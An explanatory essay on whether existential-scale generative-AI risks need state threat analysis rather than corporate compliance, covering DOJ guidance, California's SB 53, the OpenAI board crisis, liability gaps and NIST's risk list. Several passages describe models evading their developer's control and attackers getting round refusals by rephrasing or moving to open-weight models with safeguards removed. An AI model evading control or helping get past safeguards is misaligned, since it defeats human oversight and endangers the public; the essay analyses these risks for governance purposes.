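# Existential-scale risks from generative AI and risks that compliance programmes can manage: the distinction and its critics

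## What is a compliance programme, and what is an existential-scale risk?

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, code or actions from patterns learned in training. Its risks differ enormously in size. A bank's website chatbot could disclose one customer's account details to another. The bank has lawyers, auditors and a procedure for this, and it can tell the customer, pay compensation and fix the flaw. A model could also give useful help to someone planning to kill thousands of people. After such an attack, the company that built the model would have no comparable remedy.

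Some writers on AI governance conclude that a company's compliance programme can handle privacy breaches, bias, false output and copyright problems, but that mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control need the kind of analysis that states use for national security, done jointly by several countries. Others reject this division or distrust the people who draw it. This section first defines a few terms, because lawyers, engineers and security analysts use some of the same words to mean different things.

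### The models

Generative AI is usually contrasted with predictive AI, which scores, classifies or recommends. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee for a legislative hearing, uses ChatGPT as its example of generative AI and Netflix's viewing suggestions as its example of predictive AI. Generative AI also includes agents, which are programs built on generative models that act on their own, such as by running code or moving money.

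A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so California's Senate Bill 53 uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A foundation model is one that learned from broad data, gives general output and adapts to many tasks. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the definition still fits.

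An open-weight model is one whose maker has published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. Anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines, so the maker can no longer withdraw it.

A bank's chatbot and an attacker's assistant may well run on the same frontier model. The distinction is therefore between kinds of consequences, and the methods for dealing with each, rather than between safe and dangerous products.

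### The parts of a compliance programme

A compliance programme is an organisation's ongoing system of policies, assigned responsibility, controls, testing, reporting and correction, meant to keep the organisation within the law and its own rules. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives one of the fullest descriptions. The department first published this guidance in 2017 for prosecutors conducting criminal investigations of companies. Their assessment of a company's programme affects the form of any prosecution or settlement, the size of the fine, and whether the company must accept an outside monitor. Companies also use the guidance to assess themselves (Good, Dunn and colleagues, 2024, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*).

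Prosecutors start from three questions. Did the company design its programme well? Does it apply the programme in good faith, with enough money and authority behind it? Does the programme work in practice? The second question is there to catch what the department calls a "paper program", one that exists in binders and nowhere else. Under the three questions come many more detailed ones, which the department says are neither a checklist nor a formula. Applied to the bank, the main parts would look something like this:

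| Part | What prosecutors look for | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A method for finding and ranking the company's own risks, with regular updates | Staff list what the chatbot can reach and notice that it can read account records |
| Policies | Working rules that employees can find and understand | The chatbot may open an account only after an identity check |
| Responsible officer | Compliance staff with seniority, resources, access to data and a direct line to the board | A named officer has the power to delay the launch |
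| Training | Lessons that fit each job, and evidence that people learned them | Call-centre staff know what a leak looks like and whom to tell |
| Testing | Audits and trials of the controls | Testers try to coax the chatbot into revealing another customer's balance |
| Reporting | A confidential channel, protection from retaliation, proper investigation | An engineer can report the fault without risking her job |
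| Correction | An honest search for the root cause, then repair and, where due, discipline | The bank learns why the identity check failed and fixes it |
| Board oversight | Directors who have expertise to draw on and examine the right information | The board sees the incident figures and asks what changed |

Prosecutors also look at suppliers, acquisitions and pay. If the bank bought its chatbot from a vendor, they will ask how the bank vetted the vendor and whether it kept monitoring it afterwards. If executives earned bonuses from a reckless launch, prosecutors will ask whether the bank can take the money back.

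The 2024 guidance includes questions about how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, whether controls keep the technology to its intended purposes, and what baseline of human decision-making the company judges it against. Other questions cover how the company guards against deliberate or reckless misuse, including by insiders, and how quickly it can detect and reverse a bad automated decision. In *AI Safety*, a law firm's memo on the role of the board, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues add a more basic question for directors: where the risk is high, is an AI system the best approach at all?

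A newer document deals only with AI. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on companies that develop, deploy or use "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (MeriTalk, *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*). STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) traces the term to an executive order of 29 September 2026, which uses the definition of AI already in federal law. The term therefore covers the bank's chatbot, and its use in the title doesn't indicate that prosecutors are addressing machines more intelligent than people. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reported that the nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations. Under the guidance, companies should be ready to explain what their AI has authority to do and how management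 hears about incidents. Telling a system to "follow the law" is not an effective control by itself.

Both documents allow for failure. The Department of Justice accepted in 2024 that no programme can prevent every crime by a company's employees, and that one offence doesn't prove the programme ineffective. In the 2026 memo, as Smalley quotes it, a company may earn credit for a sound programme "even if it fails to prevent misconduct". This is sensible for a bank, because when a leak happens, somebody notices and the bank repairs the fault, which makes the next customer safer. Prosecutors also ask whether a company has learned from the troubles of others in its industry. Compliance programmes improve by learning from failures, which assumes that the failures are small enough to survive and common enough to learn from.

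*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of risk assessment: identifying hazards, then judging how likely and how severe each one is. This description does not limit the size of the hazard, but in the prosecutors' version the hazard is misconduct in the company's own line of business. AI governance also uses broader categories. Kumayama and colleagues summarise a scheme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with three levels of harm: to people, to organisations and to "ecosystems". Their example at the widest level is a faulty supply-management tool that disrupts supply chains well beyond the company that installed it, which is serious but falls far short of the end of humanity.

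### Existential, catastrophic and systemic risk

An existential-scale risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control. Permanence matters as much as size. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not qualify, because almost 99 per cent of humanity would survive and could probably rebuild. If AI systems held power that people could never take back, that would qualify even if few people died.

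Loss of control is broader than existential risk. It means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. If people lose control of an agent in a company's network for an afternoon, that counts as loss of control but is not existential. People who worry about extinction are concerned with a loss of control that spreads and lasts.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction. How large is a matter of choice, and legislators have chosen low numbers. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: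 deaths or serious injuries that number more than 50, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and the incident has to be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
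- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model doesn't count. The exclusion reflects what specialists call uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's ability to do harm compared with the other tools available. For example, a model that repeats alarming information from a library book gives no uplift.

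An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people rather than 50, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Both numbers are far below the scale of extinction. The world's population is about 8 billion, so 50 people are one in every 160 million. If a model stole $2 billion from a bank with nobody supervising it, the theft would meet the property test and count as a catastrophe under the statute, even if nobody was hurt.

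Extinction would also cross the threshold. But the law's definition begins at 51 injuries and has no higher tier, so a bad industrial accident and the end of the species fall into one category and carry the same duties. The main duty is for large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework (a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developer promises to apply). Developers may add higher tiers of their own. The definition also requires a single incident, but people might lose control over years, through many changes that kill nobody. And it counts casualties and dollars without separately considering permanence, which is half of what "existential" means. The law could still help prevent extinction, since safeguards against a small biological attack may well stop a large one, and a report of a minor escape could provide the crucial warning. But it may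 still leave open how much more protection the largest outcomes require.

"Systemic risk" causes more confusion than either of the other terms. In the European Union's AI Act, it is the legal name for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Academic writers use it more broadly. One taxonomy in the review by Irigoyen and colleagues sorts systemic risks into 13 categories, including discrimination, damage to democracy, warfare, harm to non-humans and irreversible change. These categories include both ordinary and existential risks, so a reader can't infer a risk's scale from the word "systemic" without knowing which definition is being used.

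### Threat analysis and the distinction itself

Threat analysis is a security method for working out who could do harm, with what intent and capability, through which vulnerability, and with what consequence. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, treats risk as a function of threat (who acts and why), vulnerability (where systems are open to failure, manipulation or misuse) and consequence (how large, lasting and far-reaching the harm is). For the mass-casualty attack, an analyst would ask which groups want to carry it out, what skills they lack, whether a model could supply those skills, and how far the damage would spread. The analysis starts from an adversary outside the company who can study the defences and change plans accordingly. A bank's compliance officer mostly deals with carelessness, temptation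 and bad software, although she also faces fraudsters, who can adapt in the same way. Loss of control fits the scheme less neatly because it is unclear what "intent" means for a machine, and the Federation suggests that policymakers first settle whether the relevant actor is a person, a person working with AI, or the AI system alone. The method also has political drawbacks. Security scholars speak of securitisation when governments treat a matter as a threat to national survival, which then justifies secrecy and exceptional powers.

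The distinction is between risks of generative AI that companies can find and control through their own governance programmes, and risks so large and hard to undo that states have to analyse them as threats and act together before the harm occurs.

This argument has no single founding text, but it recurs, often in part, in writing by people with different purposes. In its paper of May 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with frontier-model risks that it thought speculative and remote for the moment, but whose consequences might be "catastrophic or even existential". This matches the first half of the argument, except that the committee was separating two technologies, whereas a single generative model can produce both sorts of harm. The committee also did not conclude that the larger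 risks were beyond ordinary legislation, and four months later California had a statute on them. The Federation of American Scientists comes closer to the second half with a security framework for AI, but analysing a risk as a threat does not settle which institution should control it. The Federation's recommendations include incident reporting, independent evaluation and clear accountability, all of which the bank's compliance officer would recognise.

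## Who separates the two kinds of risk, and by what tests?

The people who separate the two kinds of risk come from corporate law, free-market economics, defence policy, data protection and business education. They agree that a company's own governance has a limit, but they give different reasons for it and so set it in different places.

### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Unusually, investors had put money into a business that a non-profit fully controlled, and the board's duty was to benefit humanity rather than shareholders. According to Gavin Hinks's report in Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid". Microsoft, a major investor, prepared to hire him along with key colleagues, and the staff wanted him back.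 About a week later he returned as chief executive, under a board with new members.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, concluded from the episode that companies cannot be relied on to govern catastrophic risk from AI (*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Harvard Business Review, 2023). Matteo Gatti set out the reasoning in a 2024 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. OpenAI's investors had no formal say in the company, but they didn't need one, because Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders by hiring Altman and his team. Any company that restrains itself runs the same danger, because its people can take their knowledge to a company that doesn't. Investors add to the pressure, since a company whose charter really ruled out the pursuit of profit would raise less money than a rival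 with a vaguer charter. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the result "amoral drift", and Tallarita wrote that no corporate planner had yet found a structure that prevents it.

Tallarita also argued that no contract can provide for every event, so corporate governance gives somebody the right to decide what happens to the company's assets when something unforeseen occurs. If a bank's chatbot misbehaves in a way that no policy covers, the directors can switch it off. But that right is useless if the system no longer responds to its owner. For this case he recommended "extraordinary legal controls" of the kind that governments apply to nuclear proliferation and biohazards. He still saw a use for good corporate governance in the meantime. He wanted directors who see the risks differently from the developers, and he hoped that companies could find ways to make safety profitable.

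Only the argument about control, not the one about profit, gives a reason to treat extreme risks separately, because profit can erode a privacy programme as easily as a safety mission. The crisis is also weak evidence that profit defeated safety, since the board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, not about a dangerous model that investors wanted to sell. It does show that a board with full formal power could not make its dismissal of Altman last.

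*Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey in the Harvard Law Review, concluded that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments, and left the question open for its competitor Anthropic. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter, in a paper that Governance Intelligence summarised in 2026, worry instead that directors who see themselves as guardians of humanity may sacrifice their investors' interests. If directors can do that, drift isn't inevitable, and the case for public control has to rest more on what happens when nobody can switch the system off.

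### Malicious actors and the capacity of states

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, lists its *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks* as an article in Forbes. The article divides existential risks into unintended consequences, where AI systems begin to operate outside human control, and deliberate misuse. It criticizes public debate for dwelling on scenarios from *The Terminator* and neglecting people who would use AI to do harm on purpose.

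James Broughel argues in *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the same institute, that a pause or a ban may stop well-intentioned companies while a rogue state or a group of hackers steals advanced AI or builds its own. He also separates moderate risks, for which existing rules may be enough, from existential ones, which may justify bans, strict licensing or compulsory audits, but only if somebody first demonstrates that the harm would be widespread, irreversible and fairly likely under certain conditions. But Broughel distrusts governments at least as much as companies. He points out that worldwide surveillance against dangerous AI could lead to a global totalitarian regime, which would itself be an existential threat. His argument about malicious actors counts against any rule that binds only the law-abiding, whether a company or a parliament wrote it, so it doesn't by itself favour handing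 the subject to states.

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, want national-security officials to take up the subject. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) ranks crises by how well a state can respond to them. Local authorities deal with an emergency and regional ones with a disaster. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, and at first no one can manage its effects. An existential event would overwhelm every state at once and end in the irreversible collapse of civilisation or in extinction. On this scale, an accident that injures 51 people, enough to meet the threshold in California's SB 53, would probably be an emergency.

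Drexel and Withers think that public attention goes either to bias and discrimination or to extinction, so officials overlook the catastrophes in between, such as a biological attack, a financial meltdown or an accidental exchange of weapons. They call this middle group manageable and assign it to the national-security community because it resembles threats that community already handles. By their definition, nobody could cope with an existential event, and governments could only prevent one. In June 2024 they also judged that AI had not yet obviously changed the risk of catastrophe in any field, but that was well before models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws.

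### Data-protection fines and nuclear treaties

Both methods appeared in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI safety. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernández (2025), a lawyer with experience of corporate compliance, discussed proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. She wrote that some of the proposals define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. A court could not apply such a rule before the harm happened, and no court would exist afterward.

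Hernández wants lawmakers to prohibit the precursors instead. Her examples, meant only as illustrations, include a system's ability to copy itself or to acquire resources on a large scale. Anyone who crossed the threshold would be liable regardless of intent. Nuclear agreements use such thresholds, for example 8 kilograms of plutonium. She expects that a ban modelled on the EU AI Act would fail, because the penalties would mostly be fines, which companies would treat as a business expense. She compares this with tax, where multinationals employ lawyers to stay just inside the law. She guesses that they get away with about 80 per cent of what the law was supposed to stop, which a country can tolerate in the case of tax.

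One commenter agreed that compliance lawyers would matter but thought they could not be the only protection. The commenter wrote that humanity would probably be dead already if governments had enforced nuclear non-proliferation the way they enforce data-protection law. Governments back the limits on fissile material with sanctions and sometimes military strikes, and clever lawyers don't decide the outcome. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, since inspectors need a threshold to measure and somebody must be willing to enforce it. The commenter admitted that deciding what to measure is the harder problem. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count large data centres, but they might have nothing comparable to look for if a dangerous system depended on a better algorithm that ran on ordinary hardware.

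### Writers who divide the subject differently

Michael Frank accepted that existential risk is a separate problem but proposed compliance tools for it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published his *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* in 2023, when he was a senior fellow there. He gave three reasons for starting with extinction. Politicians of both American parties cared about it. Even a small chance of extinction justifies some spending, as with the $150 million a year that NASA had been spending to track large asteroids. And a government that addresses the worst harms first is less likely to over-regulate everything else.

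Frank's proposals are mostly ordinary compliance measures. Congress could require large AI companies to appoint a chief AI safety officer. Staff who work on the most advanced research could earn safety certificates, modelled on the quality standard for aerospace manufacturers or the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Regulators could also turn good practice at one company into a rule for all. Microsoft, for example, had limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after noticing that the strangest answers came late in long ones. Frank conceded that there were few mature ideas for limiting the risk of extinction, and a limit on chat length seems unlikely to reduce it. His essay still undermines the assumption that a different kind of risk needs a different kind of institution, because biosafety levels are compliance rules that laboratories apply to organisms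 that could start a pandemic.

The most recent statement of the distinction does not argue for it. In *Anthropic’s most powerful AI model just exposed a crisis in corporate governance*, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues (2026) presented a framework from Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute for companies that use AI agents. They wrote that the security problems raised by Mythos are very different from familiar worries about privacy and intellectual property. They then defined governance to exclude the national-security effects of conflicting state laws and the oversight of frontier developers, leaving only the safeguards an ordinary business needs for its agents to work as designed. That scope is reasonable for an article addressed to chief executives, but it is not evidence that the omitted risks are beyond a company's control.

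These writers rely on five tests, though they rarely present them as tests. A good test should classify the easy cases as nearly everyone does and help classify the difficult ones.

### Can people learn from the failure and recover?

One test is whether a mistake can be corrected, which easily separates a wrong order in a shop from human extinction. Broughel observes that society may have only one chance to get its policy right on an existential risk, whereas it has many chances with ordinary risks. Sonnenfeld and colleagues say that retailers can let agents choose products, set prices and complete purchases because refunds and later adjustments correct most mistakes. The retailer also learns something from each mistake.

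The recovery test is harder to apply to privacy. Sonnenfeld and colleagues point out that nobody can reverse the exposure of personal data, yet privacy appears on almost every list of risks that a compliance programme can manage. The test is unclear because "recover" can refer to the victim or to everyone else. A customer whose medical history leaks can't make it private again, but fixing the leak protects later customers. Similarly, a wrong diagnosis can kill a patient, but hospitals still manage the risk with rules, checks and reviews of errors.

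If the test is whether society can recover, privacy risks are ones that compliance programmes can manage, as most people would expect. But so is the risk of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, because a country would survive the attack, investigate it and improve its defences. Few people would accept that many deaths in order to learn from them. To exclude the attack from this category, they have to decide how much harm is tolerable for each lesson learned, which is a moral judgement that no study of the technology will settle.

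The test also makes compliance look more reactive than it is. As Hernández notes, European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security even if nobody has broken in. But they know what inadequate security looks like largely because companies have had so many break-ins. For a harm that has never happened, regulators would have to base the standard on theory, experiments and smaller accidents that may not resemble it.

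### Is there an adversary who adapts?

A fault in a calculator doesn't adapt to attempts to repair it, but an attacker can adapt to safeguards. A terrorist seeking help with a pathogen can try one model, find that it refuses, rephrase the request, and then move to an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has removed. One company's programme governs only one of those steps. The test therefore works well for assistance with biological weapons, where analysts need to know the attacker's options across all suppliers, and for false output, where there is usually no attacker.

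Fraud is an obvious exception to the adversary test, because it involves criminals who adapt, yet bank compliance staff manage it routinely. They can do this because the losses are small and frequent, which lets them learn from experience. The adversary test therefore depends largely on the test of learning.

Loss of control is the opposite exception, a possible existential risk with no human enemy. In TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, separates risks that come from AI itself from risks that come from humans using it. The first group ranges from simple errors of computation to an AI that gains a will of its own. None of these risks involves a human enemy, so an analyst who looked for one would put the possible end of humanity in the same category as a computation error. The analyst could treat a sufficiently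 capable AI as the adversary, but that assumes the system has goals and would resist correction, which researchers disagree about. The same problem arises with the Forbes article, which counts unintended consequences as one of its two types of existential risk, although they involve no malicious actor.

### Does the harm fall outside the company?

Economists call a harm an externality if it falls on people outside the transaction. Gatti, writing in Jotwell, reads Tallarita's essay as showing that corporate governance can't solve the externalities of AI, because the company collects the profit while others bear the danger. A pandemic would be such a harm, since most of its victims would never have used the model that helped to cause it. By contrast, if a shop's pricing agent sells televisions for $5, the shop loses the money, so it has its own incentive to fix the agent.

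Separating the two kinds of risk by whether the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the company, misclassifies bias in lending. A person whose loan application a bank unfairly rejects is outside the company, and the bank may lose nothing. In the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes the bank liable, and the bank responds with testing and audits. Artists whose work a company uses in a model without paying them are also outsiders. Lawmakers require compliance programmes largely for harms of this type, which companies would otherwise leave other people to bear. An externality is therefore a good reason to have a law, but a legislator can't use it to decide whether the law should rely on a compliance officer or an intelligence agency.

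Another test is where the cause lies. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, lists catastrophic accidents that begin with failings inside a developer, such as the accidental release of a model or its theft. The victims could be anywhere, but the center recommends a better safety culture, rigorous audits, several layers of defence and strong information security, all of which a compliance programme could contain. For the danger that competition drives companies and countries to take risks, it recommends safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. In both cases the center chooses the remedy by the cause of the disaster, which seems more useful than asking who would suffer from it.

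### Is the necessary information secret or foreign?

A company knows its own products and some of its customers, but it doesn't normally know which extremist groups are recruiting microbiologists, and an intelligence agency that does know may be unwilling to say so. Nor can a company investigate an accident that a foreign government has hidden. CNAS considers China an especially likely origin of an AI catastrophe because of the Communist Party's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of news about accidents. CNAS is an American security institute assessing its country's main rival, so readers may discount its view, but a company would face the same obstacle with any government that hides accidents. The test therefore gives a sensible answer for a planned biological attack, because states hold facts that the developer needs and cannot obtain.

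For loss of control, by contrast, the government is the outsider. If a model has begun to evade instructions, the evidence is probably in the developer's test results and usage records. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposed that Congress require developers of powerful models to share documentation with a new information centre. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, wanted the centre to connect AI companies with the federal government.

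Online fraud fits no better. Many of the criminals are abroad, and a government may learn about them first, but the bank acts on the warnings it receives instead of handing the problem over. The Future of Life Institute mentions the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an American body in which trusted organisations from different sectors analyse and exchange information about cyber threats. So secrecy is often a reason to share information, and only sometimes a reason to take the decision away from the company. International work doesn't have to go through security agencies either. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) called for continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies to head off risks as they develop.

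### Can liability deter?

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. If a bank worth $20 billion would have to pay for a leak that did $50 million of damage, it has roughly the incentive its customers would want. The incentive is too weak when the harm is larger than everything the company owns.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion a year. If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, because it would go bankrupt and the remaining victims would get nothing. Its own expected loss is therefore $100 million a year. On this simple measure, it has one hundredth of the financial incentive to invest in safety that it ought to have. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would save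 society an expected $5 billion a year, but it would save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that looked only at its own accounts would refuse to buy it.

The hundredfold gap is $10 trillion divided by $100 billion. The probability cancels out, so the ratio can be calculated even though nobody knows the probability. But the probability still determines whether the gap matters. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the expected loss to society would be $10 million, and the $1 billion safeguard would be a waste of money. Broughel warns that when human survival is at stake, even a slim hope of success can seem to justify any expense, which is why he thinks ordinary cost-benefit analysis struggles with such risks. The calculation also ignores motives other than money. Executives and engineers would die in an extinction too, and they may well be more careful than their financial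 incentives require, but the law would add very little to that caution.

The liability test classifies the bank's leak and human extinction correctly, but its result depends on the defendant's wealth as well as on the harm. A start-up with $500,000 could sell a medical chatbot whose bad advice causes $50 million in injuries. The harm would be a hundred times what the company has, the same ratio as for the large developer, even though bad medical advice is an ordinary risk. A developer worth $100 billion could easily pay for a $2 billion theft by its model, even though the theft would count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

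Several legal changes could narrow the gap, including strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. In most American cases about services, a victim has to show negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are not in common usage and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute argues that developing the most advanced general-purpose models belongs in this category. It compares them to nuclear power plants, where an accident is unlikely but would be extremely severe.

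The institute suggested a threshold of about 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of the figure in SB 53, or equivalent capability. For models below that but above about 10^23 operations, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved it had taken care. The institute also proposed joint and several liability, which would let a victim recover the full amount from the developer, the company providing access to the model or the one deploying it. Those companies would then split the cost among themselves.

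The table shows how these ideas and two others apply to the same $10 trillion example, on the generous assumption that victims can always trace the harm to the model.

| Arrangement | Most the defendants can lose | Expected loss per year | Gap between society's loss and theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if victims can prove it half the time | $100 billion | $0.05 billion | 200-fold |
| Strict liability | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | 100-fold |
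| Strict liability with $50 billion of compulsory insurance | $150 billion | $0.15 billion | 67-fold |
| Joint liability with a partner worth $2 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $2.1 billion | About 5-fold |
| Liability capped at $560 million | $0.56 billion | $0.00056 billion | About 18,000-fold |

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault, but the developer has no more money to pay them. A rich partner makes a much bigger difference, and it would have good reason to inspect the developer's work. It might also decide that the business was no longer worth the risk.

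Insurers could insist on safeguards before covering a developer, but they would have no past claims from which to set a price, and they couldn't pay out $10 trillion. The nuclear industry had a similar problem. Tian, in *Selected Essays*, a personal collection on AI policy, describes the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a cap of about $560 million on the liability of American nuclear operators, combined with a shared insurance pool and government money for damage beyond it. Tian would accept a cap for frontier AI only with conditions, and would first require as much private insurance as the market can supply. A cap makes it easier for a company to operate but weakens its incentive to be careful, as the last row shows. Once a government has promised to cover the largest losses, it also has a strong interest in supervising the company itself, so the insurance scheme leads back to the public control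 that Tallarita recommended.

Courts could instead impose punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for near misses, meaning small accidents that reveal the danger of an enormous one. After a near miss, the developer would still exist and could pay. To close the gap in the example, the awards would have to add $9.9 billion a year to the developer's expected costs. If a near miss happened once a decade on average, each award would have to be $99 billion, almost the entire value of the company. If it happened once a century, the award would have to be $990 billion, which would bankrupt the company. The method therefore works only if near misses are roughly a hundred times as common as the catastrophe. It also gives developers a strong reason to conceal near misses.

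Hernández favours making it an offence to build or possess a dangerous capability. The penalty could then apply before any catastrophe or near miss, while the company is still solvent and can pay. If the penalty is prison, the company's ability to pay doesn't matter. But regulators would have to know which capabilities are dangerous and detect them in time. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which wanted strict rules, acknowledged that no established benchmark could determine a model's capacity for hazardous behaviour without extensive testing on several measures.

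## Which generative-AI risks can a compliance programme control, and how well?

Many everyday failures of generative AI are easier to measure than hazardous capabilities, because a company needs only a list of questions and someone to mark the answers to test for them. How much a compliance programme can achieve depends on the kind of failure and on whether the company built the model or only bought access to it.

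### NIST's twelve risks

Companies in the United States often start from a voluntary guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions for each. It adapts NIST's general framework for AI, which is also voluntary. The actions come under four headings: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out where the system will operate and what could go wrong), measure, and manage.

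NIST warns that an action meant for a developer may not suit a company that only deploys the model, and it leaves each organisation to choose which actions to take. The table below roughly divides the risks for a company that uses someone else's model.

| Risk on NIST's list | What the deploying company can control | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation (confident false answers) | The documents the model draws on; which questions go to staff | The tendency to invent, which comes from predicting likely words |
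| Human-AI configuration (overreliance, emotional attachment) | Warnings, and the point at which a person takes over | The habits of conversation the model learned in training |
| Value chain (poorly vetted components) | Choice of suppliers, contract terms | Training data too vast for people to check |
| Data privacy | Access to customer records | Personal details the model memorised in training |
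| Harmful bias or homogenization | Comparison of results across groups of customers | Bias in the training data; identical errors at other companies |
| Information security | What the model has permission to read and do | Hackers' use of the same model elsewhere |
| Intellectual property | Checks on what the company publishes | Whether the developer trained the model lawfully |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Filters in its own product | What the model produces for other customers |
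| Obscene or abusive content | Filters, or a decision not to offer images | Services that exist to make such images |
| Environmental impacts | Choice of a smaller model | Energy already spent on training |
| Information integrity (misinformation and propaganda) | Accuracy and labelling of its own material | Everybody else's material |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information | Refusals in its own product | The model's knowledge, and every other way to obtain it |

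The right-hand column is mostly up to the developer, because only the developer can choose the training data and watch how all its customers use the model. For example, a company using the model can stop its chatbot from opening the wrong customer's file, but it can't delete an address that the model memorised. It may not know the address is there because, as NIST observed, most developers don't disclose their specific data sources. The company can still scan the output for personal details and write protections into the contract.

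Some failures are invisible to any single company, however carefully it tests. Suppose 50 banks use the same model to sort complaints, and it misreads complaints written in a certain dialect. Each bank may find a small problem it considers tolerable, but customers who write in that dialect face it at all 50. NIST calls the reuse of one model for important decisions an "algorithmic monoculture". A regulator or the developer might notice the pattern, but a single bank's compliance officer probably wouldn't.

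Weapons information is the first risk on NIST's list, but hardly any company could manage it, because someone refused by one chatbot can turn to another. NIST's suggestions for this risk, which suit developers, are to plan tests for dangerous knowledge before building a highly capable model and to prepare to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. NIST also recommends involving national-security professionals when a system may pose risks in their field. A standard compliance document therefore already includes the other method as a step within the company's own process.

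NIST said that it covered risks supported by existing evidence and set aside speculative risks from more advanced systems. But it described weapons assistance largely as a future possibility, and cited research that found models gave minimal help beyond a search engine. That research tested models from 2024 or earlier and is a poor guide to those of 2026. NIST suggests making sure that people can deactivate a system, but loss of control is not among its twelve risks, so a company could work through the whole list without asking whether a model might escape human direction.

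In June 2026, the July 2024 generative-AI profile was still the latest edition listed on the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST had by then outlined another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure. It is also revising the framework itself, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), because the White House directed it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Three of the twelve risks in the generative-AI profile (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) are closely related to those topics. What counts as a risk for companies to manage therefore depends partly on the priorities of the government of the day.

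### ISO/IEC 42001 and the duty of directors

Nobody checks whether a company follows NIST's advice. A company that wants outside confirmation can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. It works much like the quality-management standards familiar to manufacturers. The company decides which AI systems to cover, assesses their risks and their effects on people, assigns responsibilities, applies controls, audits itself and fixes what it finds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmitigated?* that the company must also produce a statement listing every control, with a written reason for including or excluding it. An auditor can then challenge those reasons.

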